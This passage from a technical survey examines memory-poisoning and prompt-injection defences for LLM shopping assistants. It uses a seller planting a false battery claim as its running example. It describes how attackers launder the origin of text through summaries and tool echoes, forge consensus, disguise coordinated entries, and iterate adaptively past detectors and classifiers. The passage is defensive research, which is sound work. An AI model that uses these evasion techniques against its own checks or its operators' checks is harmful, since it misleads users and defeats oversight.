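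Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the side effects of such screens when nobody is attacking. A language model that checked each turn of five long conversations blocked 9 of 2,250 turns and increased token use by 1.5%. Accuracy did not detectably drop, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points. A rule that accepted only the user's text blocked nothing, because every turn in the test counted as the user's. It would block far more in a shopping assistant that reads mainly other people's pages.

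Many screens miss malicious text that isn't phrased as an order. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, GPT-5.4-mini was asked to look for planted instructions and caught 85% of messages phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as information. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a four-stage screen rejected none of 360 false memories. The same study tried adding a source score to the retrieval ranking but found no usable setting, because the score shut out any untrusted memory that competed with a moderately similar trusted one.

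### A stricter write procedure

Instead of judging whether an entry sounds malicious, an operator can limit what memory is able to hold and who can supply it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* recommends narrow, precise write policies as the simplest first defence. A shopping assistant could apply four rules:

1. **Use typed fields.** Memory holds fields such as budget, planned use, required features and minimum battery life, each with a number or a choice from a list. "At least 20 hours" fits, while a sentence praising T has nowhere to go.
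2. **Accept preferences only from the user's own words.** The model proposes an entry and points to the words that support it. Software then checks that the user typed them.
3. **Ask before saving an endorsement.** Any entry that favours or excludes a brand, seller or website needs the user's approval. Software writes the question and shows where the suggestion came from.
4. **Limit each source.** An outside source can add at most one entry in a given period, and repeating a claim doesn't make it count more.

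The second rule depends on what counts as the user's words. The software has to treat text pasted from shops and prompts filled in by links as outside text, even after the user presses send. It would then have to ask the user before saving an endorsement from the prompts that Microsoft found.

As with reviews, typed fields can't cover every need because developers can't foresee them all. When a user makes an unusual remark, such as a complaint that earbuds hurt when worn with glasses, the assistant can store it as a direct quotation. This adds free text to memory, but the text comes from the user rather than an outsider.

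Write-back can also record purchases as tastes, although the shop's records show only that the user bought T on a certain date and whether they later returned it. Item memory should also separate what the merchant wrote from what buyers did. DrunkAgent got promotional text into an item's memory through the item's description, and VirusCascade also starts from the description. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) lists DrunkAgent among the attacks in which the agent itself writes the poison, so barring outsiders from the memory store would not stop it.

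The assistant must ask the user to approve one exact entry. In MPBench, attacks triggered by an ordinary "yes" got their message saved in 68% of cases on OpenClaw and 76% on HERMES. Showing the entry with a separate "Save" button is safer than accepting a reply in the chat. But someone who clicks "Summarize with AI" without looking may click "Save" just as readily, so the assistant should ask rarely, and only about endorsements.

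A seller with five websites can get around a limit on entries from each source. A limit on outside entries about each product works even if the system doesn't know who owns the sites, but a rival could use up the allowance with a negative claim. No one appears to have published a test of all four rules in a recommender, so it is unknown how much they would reduce personalisation.

### Labels that survive a summary

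Some outside information is worth keeping, such as the results of research the user requested. The system must record that this information came from outside, but ordinary summaries often lose that fact. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to write helpful notes about what an agent had read, without asking them to track sources. In one set of cases, 96–100% of the notes presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. The models were small and mostly dated from 2024, and stronger ones may do better, but a system that relies on the model's wording to identify the source can't ensure that the notes do so.

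Xu and colleagues store each memory entry's provenance separately from the text the model writes. An entry has six parts: content, source, trust level, change history, risk labels, and a flag for outside origin. The model writes only the content. The platform fills in the rest from what it observed, such as which channel delivered the text and whether the user pressed a confirmation button. It ignores any statement in the content that the user confirmed the entry. If a label is missing, the entry gets the lowest trust level.

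The levels run from unknown, through outside content, trusted tools, the user's history and the user's confirmation, to the system itself. A summary can't raise a claim above its least trusted source:

trust(claim) ≤ min { trust(o) : o is a source that supports the claim }

The software applies this rule to each claim rather than to the whole note. Suppose one note combines the user's wish for long battery life with the seller's figure of 40 hours. A single label for the note would either downgrade the user's wish to outside content or upgrade the seller's figure to user history.

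When the software can't match a claim to its source, it gives the claim the lowest trust label. An assistant that reads web pages in every session and summarises everything together could end up with a memory in which almost everything has a low trust label. Developers can avoid this by summarising the user's messages and the outside text in separate model calls.

In this system, the labels determine which actions a memory can support. Outside content is enough to support a lookup, but a purchase needs the user's confirmation. With notes written by Qwen2.5-14B, attacks on an undefended agent caused an unauthorised action in 93.3% of the synthetic cases. With the labels in place, no attack succeeded in any of the tests, and actions that the user had confirmed still went ahead. The attacks could not succeed because ordinary software applies the rule and the labels in these tests were correct.

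*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) applies the same idea to numerical scores. It takes the lower of a source score and a content score, because a confidently worded false claim can score high on content alone.

### How an origin gets lost

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways for an attacker to hide where a text came from:

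- **Summary.** The agent rewrites T's page in its own words, and the result looks like the agent's own note.
- **Tool echo.** A trusted tool returns the attacker's text, as the shop's search does when it returns the description that T's seller wrote.
- **Manufactured corroboration.** Several planted texts agree, and the system counts them as independent confirmation.

When the agent saves a memory entry, Louck's defence, origin-bound authority, fixes what that entry may be used for. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, the agent's own notes can only provide information, and outside content cannot support an action with real consequences. Anything the agent derives from outside content, including a summary, keeps that content's label, however harmless the new wording looks.

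If a tool receives any outside content, the software labels the tool's output as outside content. The output counts as trusted only if all the inputs were trusted and the tool is on an approved list. A shop would have to draw up that list carefully, because its search tool receives only the user's query, which may be trustworthy, but returns text from sellers. The shop could approve the price field, which it controls, but not the description.

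Outside information can still become the basis for an action if two independent, trusted sources confirm the value, or if the user approves the exact action. Each approval works only once. Sources are independent if they have separate credentials, belong to separate organisations and don't draw on the same data. The shop's own battery test and a laboratory's report would qualify, but a manufacturer's specification and a listing that copies it would not, nor would five copies of T's page.

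Louck compared five rules on eight models, using actions such as payments, purchases and changes to settings.

| Rule for deciding whether memory can support an action | Attack success, direct | Attack success, origin hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| Score the content | 0% | 68% |
| Trace links between entries | 0% | 47% |
| Track sources within one session only | 84% | 68% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% |

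All five rules allowed every legitimate action that had independent confirmation. Louck wrote simplified versions of the competing defences, so the comparison shows what each kind of rule permits more than how particular products behave. The fourth rule represents CaMeL-style systems, which protect a single session and assume the stored memory is clean.

Tracing notes to their sources failed because a summary can drop the link to its source, and the software treated notes without links as trusted. In a separate test, refusing every note with a missing link cut the success rate of summary attacks from 78% to zero. Tool-echo attacks still succeeded 74% of the time because their link to the trusted tool was genuine. This rule also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

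Independent confirmation matters for usefulness. When Louck removed that option, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

Louck also checked the rule mathematically. A program searched all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and found no violation. An argument made partly by hand extends the result to larger memories. Both results assume that the software labels each channel correctly. When an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of trial attacks succeeded, and requiring a third source stopped them.

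The guarantee covers consequential actions but not slanted answers. Louck reports that untrusted memories continued to bias answers under every defence, including this one. For most recommenders, the slanted answer is itself the harm, since the attacker only needs T to rank higher. A developer would therefore have to extend the rule to the ranking, so that an outside entry never counts as the user's preference and its claims count only as much as their source is trusted. Louck did not test this extension.

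### Signed entries and random samples of memory

Labels are useful only if nobody can forge them. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, adds a signature to each memory entry when the system saves it:

tag = HMAC( K; content, session, time )

HMAC is a standard function that turns a text and a secret key into a short code. Without the key, an attacker can't compute the right code for a new or altered memory. When the assistant retrieves its memories, the software discards any whose code doesn't match. This cut the success rate of attackers who wrote straight into the database from 93–100% to zero, while the share of ordinary questions answered correctly stayed at 90%.

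The tag in this formula doesn't cover the source. If the source label is stored beside the signed content, someone with access to the database could change it from "outside" to "user" without invalidating the tag. The server should also sign the origin and the list of source entries. Sharma also recommends changing the key every 30–90 days, which invalidates all earlier memories. Shops would need to re-sign the legitimate ones, or they would lose the preferences of infrequent customers, such as someone who buys earbuds every two years.

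*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves only that an authorised component wrote an entry, not that the entry is true. The assistant is an authorised component, so its summary of T's page gets a valid signature. In Sharma's tests, attacks through the normal write path still succeeded 93–100% of the time when signatures were the only defence.

SMSR's second part, smoothed retrieval, limits what a few validly signed but poisoned entries can do:

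1. Retrieve the m signed entries closest to the request.
2. Draw k of them at random, and have the model answer from those alone.
3. Repeat until there are n answers.
4. Have a second model classify each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and return an answer from the largest class.

If t of the m entries are poisoned, the chance that a draw contains none of them is

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

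where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the worst case, every draw with a poisoned entry gives a malicious answer. The chance that at least half of the draws do so is then

δ = Σ C(n, i) · (1 − p)^i · p^(n − i), for i from n/2, rounded up, to n

If one of 20 entries is poisoned and each of five answers uses a separate draw of five entries, the probability p that a draw misses the poisoned entry is 15/20, or 0.75. The attacker needs the entry to appear in at least three of the five draws, which has a probability of 10.4%. Sharma measured an attack success rate of 8.0% over 450 trials.

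| Poisoned entries among the 20 retrieved | Bound on attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 2 | 40.2% |
| 3 | 68.4% |
| 4 | 86.0% |

The bound depends on how many honest entries are in memory. With ten honest entries and one poisoned entry, it rises to 41.5%, and the measured rate was 37.8%. New customers have few relevant entries, so the method protects them least.

It also assumes that the second model can recognise a malicious answer. Sharma's questions were about company policies and had known right answers, but a request for good earbuds has none. A recommender could instead count which product comes first in each answer. However, if the three clean draws favour three different rivals, two poisoned draws are enough to make T the most frequent choice. The chance of at least two poisoned draws in five is 37%, compared with 10.4% for at least three. The shop could let memory decide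 the top place only when a product wins at least three of the five draws, and otherwise rank without memory.

Sharma saw a similar effect when votes counted only if the wording matched. Clean answers varied in their phrasing while malicious ones repeated the same false figure, so a malicious minority could win. In one run of 15 scenarios, attacks succeeded 93.3% of the time when the system compared wording and 13.3% when it compared verdicts.

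In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which then wrote and signed the poisoned entry itself. Smoothed retrieval cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. It also lowered the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90% to 85%, and needed ten model calls per request instead of one.

Sharma suggests keeping t small by setting write quotas for each user, rejecting near-duplicates, and logging every write. A per-user quota suits a shared company memory, where the attacker has an account. In a personal shopping assistant, however, the account belongs to the victim, so a quota would restrict the shopper but not the seller. This is another reason to set the limit by outside source or by product. Holding T to one entry instead of four lowers the bound from 86.0% to 10.4%.

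### T's web page, with and without labels

Suppose a user tells the assistant that they want long battery life. While comparing earbuds, the assistant opens the page run by T's seller. The page repeats the false figure of 40 hours and describes T as the best choice for commuters.

| Stage | Without labels | With labels and write rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The page joins the rest of the session's text | Software marks the page as outside content |
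| Write-back | One note: the user wants long battery life and likes T, which runs for 40 hours | Two entries: the user's wish, in their own words, and the page's claim of 40 hours |
| Endorsement | Already part of the note | Not saved unless the user approves it |
| Later summary | T becomes the user's usual choice | The claim keeps its outside label |
| Next request | T ranks high as a known preference | The wish guides the ranking, and the claim competes with other evidence |
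| The user asks why | The assistant cites the user's own taste | The assistant can show the page |

The earlier formula for combining evidence can be used to calculate the label's effect. If the assistant starts with even odds that T runs for 40 hours, three honest reviews reporting 20 hours, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, lower the odds to 1 to 8, a probability of 11%. If the label lets the software identify the page as belonging to T's seller, the page's claim gets a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 11%. If the assistant instead treats the unlabelled note as reliable knowledge, with a ratio of 20, the probability rises to 71%.

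The label helps even when the software can't tell who runs the page. If the software treats the page as an ordinary stranger's, with a ratio of 2, the probability is 20%. Most of the protection comes from recording that the claim came from outside, which doesn't require investigating the seller.

Entries saved before the shop introduced labels have no reliable record of their origin. The shop can give them the lowest trust level, which discards much of what the assistant has stored about long-standing customers, or ask those customers to confirm the preferences that matter most. If the claim proves false, the operator can also use the recorded sources of newer entries to find everything the assistant derived from T's page.

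## Checking stored memories before use and removing bad ones

Labels and write rules still let some false claims into memory, such as the seller's figure of 40 hours for T. The assistant can check a memory again when retrieving it, since by then it knows the request and can compare the memory with others. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a note to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which seems sensible on its own but helps an attacker when the next urgent email is a scam. The paper cites a benchmark in which language-model detectors that checked entries one at a time missed 66% of the poisoned ones.

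### Comparing where related memories lead

A-MemGuard compares the reasoning that follows from each memory:

1. Retrieve several memories related to the request, four by default.
2. Have the model respond to the request from each memory separately, and reduce its reasoning to a chain, such as user → wants → long battery life → offered by → T.
3. Have a judge, another call to a language model, write the plan that most chains support and compare each chain with it.
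4. Drop the memories whose chains disagree with the plan, and save those chains as "lessons" in a separate store.
5. Draft an answer from the remaining memories, and have the model revise it if its reasoning resembles a lesson.

The lessons should stop the agent from treating its own past errors as precedents.

Wei and colleagues tested this on an agent that answers questions about health records. The agent retrieved the planted memory in every trial without a defence, and in about 2% of trials or fewer with A-MemGuard. The paper's headline reduction of over 95% fits this measure. The share of trials in which the attack changed the final result fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36% depending on the model and retriever. On general-knowledge questions, the drop in one set-up was only from 48% to 43%. The defence also roughly doubled the tokens used, from 3,600 to 7,800, and in one set-up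 it lowered accuracy on ordinary health-record questions from 83% to 71%.

Retrieving more memories made the comparison more reliable. Attacks succeeded 42% of the time with two memories, 36% with four and 4% with eight. However, *MEMSAD* (2026) notes that this check adds overhead to every request, and the overhead grows with the number of memories.

The method depends on genuine memories outnumbering planted ones. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that floods the store with consistent forged entries until they become the consensus. The method also needs at least two retrieved memories to compare. *MemForm* (2026), a memory-poisoning benchmark, adapted A-MemGuard and had to skip the comparison when only one memory was retrieved.

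A shopper's preferences can also conflict. Three notes about commuting might favour the same earbuds, while a fourth, about earbuds hurting when worn with glasses, favours a different pair. The judge could drop the fourth note as an outlier. That note's reasoning chain would then become a lesson, and the assistant would revise later answers that took the glasses into account.

### Looking for coordinated entries

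Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, start with each entry's metadata: who wrote it, when, and in which session. An attacker who plants several entries often writes them together, whatever they contain. For k retrieved memories, MemShield computes three numbers:

burst = pairs of entries written close together in time / all pairs

writer overlap = 1 − (number of different writers / k)

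context overlap = largest number of entries from one session / k

In the MemShield example, the agent retrieves four memories. One writer planted three of them in a single session, two seconds apart, and the fourth is older and legitimate. Three of the six pairs are close in time, so the burst score is 0.5. The four memories come from two writers, which gives a writer overlap of 0.5, and the context overlap is 0.75. A weighted formula combines these values into a score of 0.91. This is above the threshold of 0.78, which 95% of clean batches stay below, so MemShield flags the batch without calling a language model.

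If the metadata don't trigger a flag, a judge estimates the probability that each memory is malicious, and MemShield compares the highest estimate with a second threshold. It calibrates this threshold on N clean batches so that the chance of flagging another clean batch is at most

α + 1/(N + 1)

With α = 0.05 and N = 30, the limit on the judge's false-positive rate is 8.2%. The measured false-positive rate was 9.6%, but the metadata check adds false alarms that the limit doesn't cover.

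The judge alone caught 38% of poisoned batches on average. On Mistral-7B it caught none, because it rated even clean entries as almost certainly malicious, which pushed the calibrated threshold to its maximum. Adding the metadata check raised the average to 99% and cut judge calls by 68%. The metadata check alone also caught 99%, so the judge added almost nothing against these attacks.

Attackers can disguise the pattern. The share caught fell to 87% when they spread the entries over time, to 73% when they used different writers, and to 47% when they disguised all three signals. Deshmukh and colleagues exclude lone planted entries from the method's scope because a lone entry has no others to match.

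In a personal shopping assistant, genuine entries can look coordinated too. Suppose a shopper states a budget, a planned use, a codec and a minimum battery life in one message. The assistant saves four entries with the same writer, time and session, which gives a burst of 1, a writer overlap of 0.75 and a context overlap of 1. All three are higher than in the planted example, so the software would flag the shopper's own preferences. The developer could avoid this by checking only entries labeled as coming from outside and counting the website as the writer. Several notes from T's page would then look coordinated.

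### Trust scores that decay

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studies a health-record agent whose users share one memory. An ordinary user tries to make the agent confuse one patient's records with another's. The defence gives each candidate entry a trust score from 0 to 1, based on whether the agent's code is safe and relevant, whether its answer matches a known correct one, and whether the text contains phrases typically used to redirect records.

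When the agent retrieves entries, the software lowers each entry's score according to its age and excludes entries that score below a threshold. It also removes entries that match known attack patterns and ranks the rest by trust and similarity to the request. Sunil and colleagues ran 101 attack queries with each of two models, which also did the scoring.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
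| Candidate entries | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23, with scores up to 0.40 | 69, with scores up to 0.40 |
| Saved | 0 | 82, all with a score of 1.0 |
| Saved entries that were poisoned | 0 | 54 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the defence was so strict that it rejected every entry, leaving the agent with no memory to use. With Gemini it was too lax, and a retrieval threshold of 0.5 would not have removed any of the 54 poisoned entries. No other threshold could have separated them from the 28 legitimate entries, because all of them scored 1.0. The scores reflected how convincing the model found each entry, and the attacker had written convincing ones.

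A shop would also lack the known correct answer, which is one of the signals in these scores. The retrieval check in *When Agents Remember Too Much* depends less on how persuasive the wording is, because its judge also assesses how far the source can be trusted and keeps instructions only from trusted sources.

Decay with age can favour the attacker. Suppose trust halves every six months:

trust now = original trust × 2^(−age in months / 6)

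If trust decays with age, a shopper's wish for small earbuds, saved two years ago with a trust of 1.0, now has a trust of 0.06. The claim from T's page, saved last week with a trust of 0.6, still has 0.58. A threshold of 0.5 removes the wish and keeps the claim. Decay works better for facts that go out of date, such as prices, than for facts that rarely change, such as the shape of a shopper's ears.

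Legitimate memories gave more protection in this study. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. With six legitimate entries in memory, two of them about the patient in question, it succeeded about 7% of the time. Retrieving more entries weakened this protection, and the attack's success rate rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three. In the A-MemGuard tests, retrieving more memories helped the defender because the system compared them before using them.

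### Rerunning the recommendation without a memory

A memory's text may look harmless even when it determines the result. Qian (2026), in *Visual Inception*, therefore measures each memory's effect. CognitiveGuard, the defence in that paper, removes one retrieved memory m, runs the agent again and computes

RDS(m) = 1 − cos( S(P), S(P₋ₘ) )

RDS stands for reasoning divergence score. P is the agent's plan with all its memories, P₋ₘ is the plan without memory m, and S turns a plan into an embedding. If the two plans have the same meaning, the score is 0. CognitiveGuard flags a memory if its score exceeds 0.7 or if a language-model judge rates it as barely relevant to the request.

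Qian tested CognitiveGuard on a simulated agent for shopping, interior design and travel, which remembers photos that users upload. The attacker makes barely visible changes to a photo so that its embedding moves towards that of a target product. The photo has no effect until a related request retrieves it weeks later, and it contains no text for a filter to find. CognitiveGuard also cleans each photo on upload by adding noise and having an image model reconstruct it, which takes 0.3 seconds.

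An attack counted as successful if the agent recommended the target and further checks attributed this to the altered photo.

| Defence | Attack success | Time added to each request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | None |
| Provenance tracking | 79.8% | 0.08 s |
| TrustRAG, adapted to images | 48.7% | 0.4 s |
| Cleaning photos on upload, nothing else | 45.2% | None |
| CognitiveGuard, light version | 12.1% | 1.5 s |
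| CognitiveGuard, full version, reruns in parallel | 8.3% | 1.8 s |
| CognitiveGuard, full version, reruns in sequence | 8.3% | 6.5 s |

The light version uses a smaller model and checks three memories instead of five. The TrustRAG in this table is based on a different system from the clustering filter of the same name described earlier. The one in the table drops images with little relevance to the request and has GPT-4 check the recommendation against what the agent retrieved.

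Provenance tracking barely helped. The version Qian tested recorded each photo's arrival time, source and file fingerprint, and checked for suspicious sources and later tampering. The attacker uploaded the altered photo as an ordinary user and never changed it afterwards, so all the records were correct. Labels that limit what outside content may do are a stronger use of provenance, but they could fail here too, because an altered photo that a shopper finds online and uploads carries the shopper's own label.

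The threshold determines how many legitimate memories CognitiveGuard flags. At 0.7, the false-positive rate was 3.2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 cut the attack success rate to 5.1% but raised false positives to 12.4%. At 0.9, false positives fell to 0.9%, but 28.5% of attacks succeeded.

Attackers who knew the defence succeeded more often. When they adjusted the photo to survive cleaning, keep the RDS low and seem relevant to the judge, 18.4% of attacks succeeded. When they had full access and also accounted for the judge's majority vote over three calls, 24.7% succeeded.

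RDS may be too coarse to detect changes in a product list. It exceeds 0.7 only when the cosine similarity between the two plans' embeddings is below 0.3, so the plans must be about quite different things. If a memory only replaces a rival's name with T's in a paragraph about earbuds, the embeddings may hardly differ. A recommender can instead compare the ranked lists directly.

### A leave-one-out check on T

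Suppose a shopper told the assistant months ago that earbuds must cost under $80 and last at least 30 hours. The assistant has also saved the claim from T's page that T runs for 40 hours. It keeps the products that meet the shopper's requirements and ranks them by battery life. Three affordable rivals, A, B and C, really do last at least 30 hours. For each memory m, the assistant reruns the ranking without it and computes

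D(m) = 1 − (number of products in both top-three lists) / 3

| Memory removed | Who supplied it | Top three | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | T, A, B | |
| Costs under $80 | The shopper | T, A, B | 0 |
| Lasts at least 30 hours | The shopper | F, G, A | 0.67 |
| T runs for 40 hours | T's page | A, B, C | 0.33 |

Without the 40-hour claim, the assistant uses the shop's measurement of 20 hours, and T no longer qualifies. Without the shopper's battery requirement, it ranks by reviews, and two new products, F and G, come first. Removing the shopper's requirement therefore changes the list twice as much as removing the planted claim. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the requirement and keep the claim, while a threshold of 0.3 would remove both.

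The size of the change shows how much a memory matters, but a large change doesn't mean the memory is false, because preferences are supposed to change the ranking. The assistant can use the check to choose which memories to investigate, then look at their labels. It should keep a requirement that is in the shopper's own words, and compare an influential outside claim with the shop's measurement or other sources.

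Leave-one-out checks can also miss planted memories that support the same recommendation. Suppose a second website run by the seller repeats the 40-hour figure, and the assistant saves that too. Removing either entry leaves the other to support T, so the top three stays the same and both entries score 0. Only removing both brings back A, B and C. Qian found that two altered photos with the same target strengthened the attack by 6.7 percentage points. Qian left the removal of several memories at once to future work because of the number of combinations. With 20 memories, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. *MemPoison* (2026) likewise found that poison is harder to detect when it works only if the agent retrieves several entries together.

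Labels make this search much shorter. The assistant can rerun the ranking without any outside entries and stop if the top three doesn't change. If it does change, the assistant can remove the outside entries about one product at a time, which takes at most ten more reruns for the ten earbuds. Both websites' claims about T would disappear in the same rerun. This works only if the labels are still there. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that the wording of a memory can't replace them.

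### Fading and purging

An operator who suspects an entry but can't confirm that it is false can reduce its influence instead of deleting it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, give each memory a weight w between 0 and 1 and multiply its retrieval score by that weight. After each round of checks, a suspect memory's weight changes to

w × exp(−λ)

where λ is larger for more suspect memories and smaller for those that have proved useful. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 1 falls to 0.14 after four rounds. If a memory later passes the checks and has proved useful, its weight rises again, so a mistake isn't permanent. The method, called DREAM, cut the success of one kind of attack on a health-record agent by over 95%. It was up to 2.13 times as fast as A-MemGuard and used up to 37.7% fewer tokens.

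DREAM identifies suspect memories by adding random noise to each memory's embedding and measuring how stable it remains. But if all embeddings have the same length, the noise shifts each of them by a similar amount. The score then depends mainly on how closely a memory resembles the average of all memories, and those closest to the average look most suspect. In a shopping assistant, these could be the user's most typical preferences.

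Once the operator confirms that a memory entry is bad, letting it fade is too slow and ordinary incident response isn't enough. Singh and Singhal (2026) point out that even after the operator patches the software and changes the passwords, a restarted agent can retrieve the same poisoned memory and act on it again. In their experiments with two agent frameworks, the unauthorised behaviour continued after standard remediation and stopped only when they purged the memory.

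Deleting the whole memory would remove the malicious content, but the shopper would lose every preference. More selective repair often fails. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the 310 cases in *MemSecBench* on 24 combinations of agent, memory software and language model. Malicious content got into memory and stayed there in 84.2% of cases. When the agents then tried to repair the poisoned memories, they removed the malicious content and kept every legitimate memory that the case required in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. Replacing an agent's built-in memory with another system changed this success rate by as much as 41 percentage points, so an operator should test repair before choosing memory software.

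### Finding what a bad entry produced

The assistant may have used T's false battery figure many times before the shop discovers the error. It might have saved a comparison that puts T first, then a shortlist based on that comparison, then a note that the shopper favours T. Deleting the original claim does not remove these three later entries.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, represent memory as a graph, with a link from each entry to everything that the agent produced from it. If F is the set of bad entries, the affected set is

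C(F) = F and every entry that can be reached from F by following the links

The repair then has four steps:

1. Withdraw the whole affected set, so that the agent can't use any of it during the repair.
2. Work out which derived entries still have enough honest support, and choose those worth the cost of rebuilding.
3. Rebuild them in order, starting with those that others depend on.
4. Test each new version, and return it to memory only if it passes.

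The assistant could rebuild the comparison and the shortlist using the shop's figure of 20 hours for T. The note that the shopper favours T has no other support, so it stays deleted.

Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when a source is deleted, corrected or replaced by a new version. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries in use. *MEMOREPAIR* left none in use because it withdraws all affected entries first, though this assumes a complete record of the links. After deletions, it rebuilt only 22.4% of the repairable entries on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other, where most derived entries couldn't exist without the deleted source.

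Few assistants keep a complete record of such links. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) partly makes up for this by using a model to infer from the dialogue which memories depend on which. The model is given only part of the memory at a time, so it can miss links. Recording the source when the assistant saves an entry is more reliable. Munirathinam (2026), who proposes a common format for agent memory called *memorywire*, reports that the source field helped most in recovering a poisoned store.

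Even with a source field, a note that mixes the shopper's wish for long battery life with T's false figure is hard to repair, because deleting the note to remove the figure also removes the wish. Munirathinam's format hides deleted entries by default instead of erasing them, so a person can still recover the wish or investigate the attack. Permanent erasure is a separate option for cases such as privacy requests.

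### Rolling back

A rollback restores a copy of the memory from before the attack. It doesn't require links between entries, but it discards everything stored since. If the assistant read T's page on 1 March and the shop discovers the problem on 1 June, the shopper loses three months of genuine preferences. The system can recover them by starting from the old copy and reprocessing the saved sessions without T's page. This takes many model calls, and the shop must have kept the sessions.

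Deleting memories also doesn't undo reasoning that already used them. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case with three poisoned memories that state the same wrong conclusion at different levels of detail. Several repair methods deleted the memories, but the agent still gave the wrong answer. It gave the right one only after the system also reran the steps that had relied on those memories and looked up the evidence again. This is one illustrative case, but the same thing could happen in a shopping session. If the assistant has already shortlisted T, the shortlist remains in its prompt after the shop cleans the memory, so the assistant has to rank the products again.

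If the shopper bought T because of the false figure, the purchase stays in the order history, but the system should delete any taste the assistant inferred from it and undo the purchase's effect on T's item memory.

After the repair, the shop can rerun the affected requests to check that T's exposure has returned to its clean baseline (an E@3 of 0.10 in the earlier example) and has not fallen to zero. The shop must also block the page or mark its battery figure as false. Otherwise, the assistant could save the same claim the next time it opens the page.

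## Testing the defences against attackers who adapt

Most of the attack success rates so far come from texts that researchers wrote without looking at the defence. But the seller of T edits the description while the shop's filter is already running, looks up T's rank and edits again.

A test on fixed texts measures a defence's average performance, but the seller needs only one text that works. If a filter catches 99 of 100 planted descriptions, its recall is 99%, but the seller can keep the one that got through online for months and copy it to other listings. Fixed tests also overstate how well a detector works when its developers trained it on similar attacks, as GuardAgent's did.

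Retrying helps even a seller who learns nothing from failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. At one edit a day, 200 attempts take less than seven months. A seller with 20 similar listings could make them in ten days by editing each listing once a day.

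A defence that blocks every test attack can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If none of 200 test attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a seller who makes 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so developers should measure the effect of retries directly. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card (the developer's safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would reach 86% after ten tries, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Attacks probably succeeded early on some tasks and never on others. In a constrained coding environment,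 all 200 attempts failed. However, an attacker who sees why a text failed can improve faster than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

### The Attacker Moves Second

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence against fixed tests. They attacked twelve published defences, some designed to stop planted instructions and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

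Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks repeat one loop: propose some texts, score how well each works against the defended model, keep the best, and use them to write the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrites the texts. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model also learns from the scores. Nasr and colleagues picked the version they thought most likely to beat each defence, and also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

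| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to take orders from one channel only | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions | 96% |
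| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate classifier | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

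Spotlighting and sandwiching let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and Meta-SecAlign 2%. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

One successful text got past sandwiching by presenting the attacker's task as a step that the user's own task required, so repeating the user's request did not discredit it. The classifiers missed texts that read like routine office notices. They could not have flagged these without also flagging many honest notices, and the same difficulty arises with product descriptions.

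These experiments don't predict how often an attack on T's rank would work. The attackers were trying to produce tool calls, fixed phrases or forbidden answers, not a higher ranking. They also received the classifiers' confidence scores, which a seller can't see, though the seller can get a cruder signal from T's rank. Nasr and colleagues used a great deal of computing power, so they tested whether a defence could fail, not how much computing power an attacker would need to break it. They still recommend detectors as one component, because detectors use few resources to stop unsophisticated attacks.

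### A procedure for a recommender

An operator can adapt the method to a shop as follows.

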